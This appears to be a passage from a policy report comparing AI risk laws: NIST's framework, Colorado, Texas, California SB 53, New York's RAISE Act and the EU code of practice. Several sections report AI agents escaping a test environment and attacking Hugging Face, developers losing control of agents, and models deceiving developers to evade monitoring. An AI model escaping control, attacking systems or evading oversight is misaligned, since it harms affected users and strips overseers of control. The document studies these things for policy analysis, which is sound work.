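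The framework has four functions. The "govern" function covers setting policies and deciding who in an organisation is responsible for AI risks. "Map" covers working out what a system is for and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing the system and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first and acting on them. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, which describe outcomes for the organisation to achieve.

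Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 of these outcomes and paraphrases the first as "Understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements for AI". One company might file a two-page memo from a lawyer, while another might employ ten people to follow new laws and change its products accordingly. Both could claim to have achieved the outcome, because the framework does not specify how much understanding is enough. Similarly, the outcome on bias calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and document the results, but sets no limit on how unfair the results may be.

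The AI framework has no pass mark and no list of assessment objectives like the one for Pentagon suppliers. This suits a voluntary document, because a hospital and a games company can each decide how much effort a risk deserves. But a court ruling on compliance has to find that a company either complied or did not.

### Colorado makes the framework part of a duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care or certain other services. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) describes it as the first American law to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively. The law required developers, who make these systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the software.

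Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable, taking into account the guidance in NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable document, as well as the deployer's size and the data it handled. A deployer that departed from NIST's advice did not automatically break the law, but it needed a good explanation.

The act also offered an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to prove. To use it, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, a company had to discover and fix its violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. The company also had to be otherwise in compliance with the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative.

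Colorado accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a defence in discrimination cases, although the European Commission had rejected the standard for the AI Act. This was less risky because the company also had to have fixed the violation and could not rely on good paperwork alone.

Colorado adopted the framework less than 16 months after NIST released it, whereas RP 75, the offshore safety practice, had been in use for 17 years before it became compulsory.

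### Repeal before the first day

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. In August 2025 they postponed its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. An update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) attributes the delay to business concerns about the law's complexity and companies' readiness.

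The company xAI then challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Colorado's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Legislators introduced a replacement bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). The legislature passed it on 12 May and Polis signed it two days later.

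The duties in the 2024 act therefore never applied, and nobody can know whether the NIST framework would have reduced discrimination in Colorado.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removed the NIST provision, although secondary accounts disagree on this. The enacted text replaces the entire part of the state code that contained the 2024 act, and it mentions neither NIST nor any other risk management framework. It also says in two places that complying with the new act is no defence to breaking another law.

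The new act mostly requires disclosure. A deployer must tell consumers when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. Consumers can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Holland & Knight (2026) note that the act makes special provision for insurers, creditors, schools and health organisations, among others.

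These duties are far easier to check than a risk management programme. An investigator can find out whether a rejected applicant received an explanation within 30 days, but would struggle to judge whether a company had "mapped" its risks well enough. Colorado has made the law easier to enforce by requiring less of what the 2024 act was meant to achieve, since a company can send every notice on time without ever testing its software for bias.

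Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and the legislature does not seem to expect many cases. It gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40 per cent of one full-time employee's time. The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

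### A narrow shield in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, but does not require a risk management programme. Its main prohibitions, in *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. A company may not, for example, deploy a system in a way intended to encourage suicide, or develop one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

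NIST's work appears only in a list of defences. A court cannot find a defendant liable if the defendant discovered the violation through feedback from someone who believed a violation had occurred, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review defence also requires the defendant to substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024, suggests ways to apply NIST's general AI risk framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

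A company that finds the same violation by testing does not need a framework, and neither does one that fixes the problem in time. The attorney general, who has almost exclusive power to enforce the chapter, must give a company 60 days' notice before suing. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, documents the cure and makes any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat.

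The NIST defence therefore matters mainly when a company cannot cure a violation or has not done so in time. The penalty for a violation that cannot be cured is between $80,000 and $200,000. Colorado's 2024 defence required the company to discover and cure the violation, whereas the Texas clause mentions only discovery. Read literally, the Texas clause would protect a company that found a violation and did nothing about it, though a court might well reject that reading.

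### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a retailer with shops in Colorado and Texas buys software that ranks job applicants. The software was trained on past hiring decisions and gives lower scores to people over 50, although nobody at the retailer intended this. The retailer follows ISO/IEC 42001 and both NIST documents. After six months, the retailer finds the pattern in an internal review and corrects it.

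If Colorado's 2024 act had taken effect, the attorney general could have accused the retailer of failing to take reasonable care. The retailer would have replied, and had to prove, that it had found and fixed the problem itself while following the named frameworks. The case might have depended on whether a company that complied with the framework would have taken six months to notice the problem. The framework sets no deadline, so either side could have brought an expert to support its view.

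Under Colorado's replacement act, the biased scores do not themselves violate the new duties. If the retailer gave applicants the required notices, explanations and opportunity for review, it has complied, even if it never checked for bias. If it did not give the notices, following NIST's framework is no defence. Applicants may still be able to sue under the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law. A court would then divide liability between the retailer and the software's developer according to their fault, and a contract clause that shifted the cost of the retailer's own discrimination to the developer would be void.

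In Texas the retailer has probably not violated the AI chapter, so it would not need the NIST defence. The law bans discrimination only when it is intentional, and worse results for one group are not enough by themselves to prove intent.

The Texas defence would come up if a manager had deliberately set the software to reject everyone over 50 and a court treated that as the retailer's intent. If an internal review uncovered the setting, the retailer could avoid a penalty by showing that it substantially complied with the NIST profile or another framework. If a rejected applicant's complaint had led to the discovery, it could avoid a penalty without showing compliance with any framework. The defence is thus least relevant to accidental harm, which good risk management is best at preventing.

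### When the most recent version changes

Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, which makes the reference dynamic. This helps the law keep up with a field that changes as quickly as AI, but it also lets a federal agency change a state defence without anyone in Texas voting on it.

On 23 July 2025, a month after the Texas governor signed HB 149, the White House published an AI Action Plan directing NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction concerns the main framework rather than the profile, but NIST would have reason to make the two consistent because the profile's twelve risk categories include harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts.

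NIST could carry out the instruction by deleting a few phrases, or it could drop the outcomes on bias. If it dropped them, a Texas company could do less to look for discrimination and keep the same defence. The state legislature could respond by naming the 2024 edition in the statute, but it normally meets only every other year.

A stricter revision would cause the opposite problem. The Texas act gives companies no time to adapt, so a company that complied with the old version might stop complying as soon as the new one is published. The act also doesn't specify whether the relevant version is the one current when the violation occurs, when it is discovered or when the lawsuit is filed.

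The option of using another recognised framework reduces these risks. A company that dislikes NIST's revision can follow ISO/IEC 42001 instead, or argue that the earlier NIST edition is still a recognised framework. But the Texas act does not define "recognised" or require the alternative to be as strict as NIST's profile. Colorado's 2024 act required alternatives to be at least substantially equivalent, which would have given a court some basis for rejecting a weak one.

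NIST has been slow to make the changes. Its website still described the revised framework as "in progress" in August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan. Meanwhile, in April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

A second political decision may affect the framework's title. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. Agencies do not have to rewrite historical documents, and for now the new term covers the same technology as the existing federal definition of AI. In November NIST (2026) issued draft guidance on attacks against machine learning as a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence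 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have applied the order unevenly. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) now carries the new name but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old one.

The Texas act identifies the profile by its full title. If NIST publishes the next edition under a new title, a lawyer could argue that it is a different document and that the 2024 edition remains the most recent version. A court would probably look at the content rather than the title, but Texas could have avoided the argument by adding "or any successor document".

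### Do safe harbours work?

Colorado's original defence and the Texas one resemble those in older state cybersecurity laws. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies a defence against claims that inadequate security caused a data breach. The company must show that its written security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-171, which the Pentagon requires its suppliers to follow. How much a company must do depends on its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version. The Texas AI act has no such transition period.

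Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, and Iowa did in 2023. Their spread shows that legislators and businesses like the idea but does not show that the laws make data safer. Courts appear to have had few chances to apply Ohio's defence, partly because many data breach lawsuits settle or fail on other grounds. A useful study would compare security practices and breaches at similar companies in Ohio and neighbouring states, before and after 2018. The law's effect would still be hard to isolate, because large companies often follow the same framework everywhere to satisfy customers or insurers.

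In principle, a safe harbour suits a young field. It rewards companies for trying a framework without forcing everyone to follow one that may turn out to be useless. If engineers find a better method, companies can switch to it without breaking the law, though they may lose the protection.

But the value of a safe harbour depends on the liability it removes. Ohio's defence applies to lawsuits that thousands of customers might bring together, so companies have some reason to spend money to qualify for it. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue under the AI chapter, the main offences require intent, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation. Companies therefore have little reason to spend much on following NIST's profile just for the Texas defence. Colorado's 2024 act would have given them a stronger incentive, because they could have violated it through carelessness.

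NIST's outcomes are vague, which weakens the incentive further because a company that cannot tell whether it complies cannot count on the defence. Small companies without specialist lawyers will find compliance hardest to judge. If courts settle the doubt by accepting any tidy set of documents, they will protect companies that have done only the paperwork. NIST or a state could reduce the problem by choosing a few outcomes that an outsider can check, such as whether a company tested for bias before using a system and acted on the results.

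Legislators also have to decide who bears the loss if a framework fails. Under Ohio's law, a customer harmed by a data breach may lose a claim because the company followed a framework, even though the framework did not prevent the breach. The Colorado and Texas AI defences were less harsh, because they applied to cases brought by the state and left people's claims under other laws in place. Connecticut's cybersecurity law protects companies that follow a framework from punitive damages but still lets victims seek compensation. Similar protection would be a more sensible reward for following the NIST AI framework while nobody knows how much harm it prevents.

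## Frontier AI companies' own safety frameworks in law

Colorado and Texas pointed companies to a framework that a federal agency had written. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since 1 January 2026, instead requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Some companies had been doing this voluntarily since 2023, and New York and the European Union now expect it too.

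### Promises without a regulator

In a frontier safety framework, the developer usually names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, describes the tests that would reveal it, and promises certain protections if a model turns out to have it. Anthropic published the first prominent example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

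Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. No government could enforce these promises. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted only 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, although more companies had joined the pledge since Seoul.

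An earlier set of promises gives better evidence of how far companies keep their word. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed scoring guide. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

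A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the method counts only public evidence and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security. But the scores do mean that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promise. A law can address this problem without deciding which safety methods work.

### How California arrived at SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics objected to SB 1047 because it created new liability for harm caused by AI and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify". In September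 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which draws on the report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If legislators act early, they may entrench methods that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and *Trust but Verify*, so its account is sympathetic.

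The legislature also wanted to make existing practice more uniform. It found that publishing a framework was already an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough (copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Who and what the act covers

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained one or started to. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

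The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore does not cover biased hiring software, which is the subject of the Colorado and Texas laws.

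### What the framework must address

The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the protections it will then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the internal governance that ensures all this happens. It must also cover models that only its own staff use, including the risk that such a model will get around the company's oversight.

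One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. This falls well short of incorporation by reference, because the act names no standard, and a developer could apparently comply by explaining that it has found none worth using. But a developer that writes "we follow ISO/IEC 42001" in effect makes that standard binding on itself, because departing from it would breach the framework. The company, rather than a legislature, chooses the standard and the edition, and can later drop it.

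A large developer also has duties beyond its framework. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

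### How a company may change its framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. Nobody has to approve the change, and the act does not require the new version to be as protective as the old one. A company could therefore work under a weaker rule for up to 30 days before the public heard of it.

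Under California's SB 53, a frontier AI company writes and can amend the safety framework it has to follow. By contrast, when ASME loosens a rule in its boiler code, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep the stricter version in force.

### What the state can punish

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. For a company just large enough to qualify, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether releasing one model without three promised tests is one violation or three.

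So the state can mainly enforce what a company's own framework says. Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model, before release, for whether it could help someone make biological weapons. If the developer releases a model without that test, it has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. A second developer promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" and also releases an untested model. The second developer has probably complied with its framework, even though its model may be more dangerous.

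The rule on misleading statements is broader, because it covers what a developer publishes anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company cannot lawfully keep a modest framework and claim elsewhere to have protections it does not have. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

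The act also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Their reports matter a good deal because the act does not assign anyone to inspect developers. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits for some AI systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

### New York's version

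New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley describes the changes in its comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an annual independent audit. The final act drops both provisions. It also drops the original's whistleblower protection, although California's law has one. It takes its framework requirements and its definition of catastrophic risk from California.

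The act is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and renew it at least every two years. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, including further reporting requirements. Large developers will pay fees towards the office's costs, as nuclear plants do for their regulator.

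The rulemaking power may be the most important difference, since it lets the office respond to poor frameworks without waiting for the legislature. The office has not yet had a chance to use this power, because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
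|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

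### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that make general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

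The duties are short and general, so independent experts drafted a code of practice to add detail, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company writes a framework much like the one California requires and sends it to the Commission. It must also set criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, and hold back a model that fails them.

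Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Following the code does not give the provider a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards and common specifications. The Commission can accept the provider's demonstration, but it does not have to disprove anything before deciding that the provider has failed to mitigate a risk. The code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

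Legislators had reason to give the code less weight than a European standard, because it has not gone through the same public enquiry and national votes and they meant it as a stopgap. Companies still have reasons to sign. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

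EU law requires developers to mitigate risk regardless of what they have promised, and California law does not. A developer that writes a weak framework and keeps to it complies with SB 53's framework requirement but could still breach Article 55 in Europe.

The code's commitments are often general too, and official reports have begun to spell them out. Commitment 8 requires a provider to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk within the company: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that it is managed soundly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment from its wording, context and purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for allocating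 the four responsibilities.

The checklist is not binding, but a company that leaves an item blank can expect to be asked about it, and a voluntary code may in this way become a requirement in practice without any vote. Officials, like inspectors of offshore safety programmes, will find it easier to confirm that a company has appointed a risk owner than to confirm that this person could stop a profitable release.

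### A number for computing power

The thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations, which refer to the computation used to train a model, are technical numbers fixed in law, like the exposure limits OSHA adopted in 1971. If 100,000 chips each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29. The higher figure goes back at least to an October 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

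A threshold based on training operations is useful because a developer can calculate the number before training begins, but can discover what the model is able to do only afterwards. The threshold is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in October 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Better training methods could also produce more capable models with fewer operations.

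A developer can also stay under the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models, but the final version does not. Both states do count any later fine-tuning towards the total, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting the training into stages.

California can change its threshold only by statute, but unlike OSHA's exposure limits, the threshold has a scheduled review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account international standards, federal law, and whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The legislature then decides whether to act on the advice.

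The EU built more flexibility into its threshold. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure unless the Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose such risk. The figure is therefore a starting point for judgment, which is appropriate because it is unlikely to stay accurate for long. But a developer just below the threshold cannot be sure it is exempt.

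### Do companies weaken their promises?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. The group points out that the law does not prevent a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and it does not require a company that finds a serious danger in a model already in use to reduce the danger. A company can also abandon a promise by publishing a new policy. The text of the act confirms these points. The group called New York's original bill a better model, but New York then removed the provisions the group had praised.

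The opposite worry is that the law is strict enough to make companies cautious about what they write. Breaking a promise used to risk only embarrassment but can now lead to a fine, so a company's lawyers have reason to replace "will" with "may".

Each side can find some support in the revisions so far. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. Two months later it rewrote the voluntary policy, dropping a promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. It told Time magazine that binding itself alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

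One would expect a company that wants to limit its legal exposure to keep two documents, but the voluntary one also leaves room for ambitions that lawyers would keep out of a binding text. The law is less likely to explain why the company dropped its promise, because the promise was in the voluntary document and the company gave competition as the reason. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

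Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They expected this because investors who pay for expensive training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. On this evidence, competition weakens promises with or without a law, and SB 53 does little to stop it. But the evidence covers revisions by only two companies, and a proper test would compare every developer's binding and voluntary texts, clause by clause, before and after January 2026.

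Even if a company leaves a promise in its framework, the wording may be too vague to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. To settle such a dispute, a court would have to decide what the company meant by its own framework, which the company can revise.

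### The first serious incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned nine months earlier that the threshold was high and that governments might therefore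 learn too little. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower one. The European code sets a lower threshold, asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the act before the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

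On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 53 punishes similar conduct, but Bonta sued under the state's much older unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. He also wants a court order to end the alleged practices, which may matter more to OpenAI than the money. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

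Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while disclosing only 27 incidents publicly. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, a subpoena produced more information than the disclosure law did, which weakens the case for relying on companies to report on themselves.

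Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so these groups also rely on the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Anthropic's warning, in its filing for a stock market listing, that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

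A lawyer who reads that complaint may well advise clients to write less about risk. But securities law also penalises a company for omitting a serious risk from such a filing, which helps explain why the warning was there. SB 53 penalises misleading statements about risk too, but it has no comparable penalty for promising too little.

### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where Congress has validly displaced, or pre-empted, state law. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state rule, and New York has copied this provision. Both provisions are written for a federal law that does not yet exist.

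Republicans in Congress have tried several times to block state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove one such measure from a budget bill, and supporters were circulating new wording by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt them.

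The idea also has some Democratic support. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

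In late November the dispute was still about how much the government could do without a new statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The claim is sound for presidents, since an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. It is too broad for agencies, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the necessary power.

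A federal pre-emption statute would not necessarily end the lawsuits against OpenAI and its competitors. If Congress blocked only laws written specifically for AI, California would lose SB 53 and could no longer make developers publish a framework. It could keep suing them under its general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, including over misleading statements about safety.

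## How mature should a practice be before it is made binding?

California let frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks partly because nobody yet knew which safety methods worked. Legislators who make a young practice compulsory may force everyone to use a bad method, but if they wait, people may get hurt.

### Reasons to wait

Engineers' first methods are often wrong. If a legislature makes a bad one compulsory, every company has to pay to follow it, and the public may feel protected when it is not. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter on regulating frontier AI, points out that a specific rule aimed at a poorly understood risk can easily fail to address that risk or cost companies more than necessary.

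But a flawed rule may still be better than none. OSHA's old limit for n-hexane is weak, but it protects workers better than no limit, and many other chemicals have none. The type of flaw matters, because companies can do more than a weak limit requires but can't legally avoid a harmful method that a rule requires. Delaying a rule also yields no new evidence unless someone is testing the practice in the meantime.

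Laws change slowly, as OSHA's frozen exposure limits show, but the delay depends heavily on how the legislature arranges for revisions. A new edition of ASTM's toy standard can become American law in 180 days, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes about three years to adopt an edition of the boiler code. A legislature that expects a practice to change can write a similar procedure into the original statute. It then has to pay for officials who understand the subject well enough to use the procedure, and such people are scarce in a new field.

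A legal minimum can also draw effort away from better methods. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, observe that a rule requiring a particular technology can remove a company's reason to look for a cheaper one that works as well. Some companies even cheat. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests.

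However, companies that stop at the minimum might have done even less without a law, and many large companies have adopted stricter limits than OSHA's old ones. An equivalence provision protects a company with a better method only if the regulator can tell that the method is better, which is often not possible in a young field.

### Reasons to act early

Voluntary practices can fade when they cost money. While safety management programmes for offshore oil were voluntary, the share of production they covered appeared to fall sharply. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety promise and gave competition as its reason.

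Some voluntary practices survive competition. Coglianese and Lazer note that many European firms followed the EU's voluntary guidelines on environmental management, which rest on the idea that pollution is often a sign of waste. A practice that saves money can last without a law, but a precaution that delays a product probably cannot. Even a law will not preserve that precaution if the company can rewrite its own duty, as SB 53 allows.

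Harm may also come before the practice is ready. Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules only after the Brockton explosion. But the explosion helped show engineers that larger boilers should not have lap seams, and a law passed ten years earlier might have relied on inspectors tapping the plates with hammers. Learning from accidents is tolerable when each accident does limited harm, but it is a poor plan for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

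Finally, a binding duty can produce the data that engineers need to improve a practice. This was a main argument for SB 53. But compulsory reports improve knowledge only if somebody can check them, because a company that must report bad news has a reason not to look for it or report all of it. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI made public only some of the incidents in which it lost control of agents.

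### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

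Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct once they knew more. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

On this view, legislators should ask how hard a mistake would be to undo as well as how mature the practice is. They can easily shorten a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if it proves too long. A certification system is much harder to change because companies, assessors and training courses come to depend on it, as the Pentagon's suspended programme shows. Waiting can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them.

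### Requiring a plan and leaving the method open

A management-based rule is a middle course between waiting and prescribing a method. It requires companies to plan how to control a risk but lets them change their methods without a new law.

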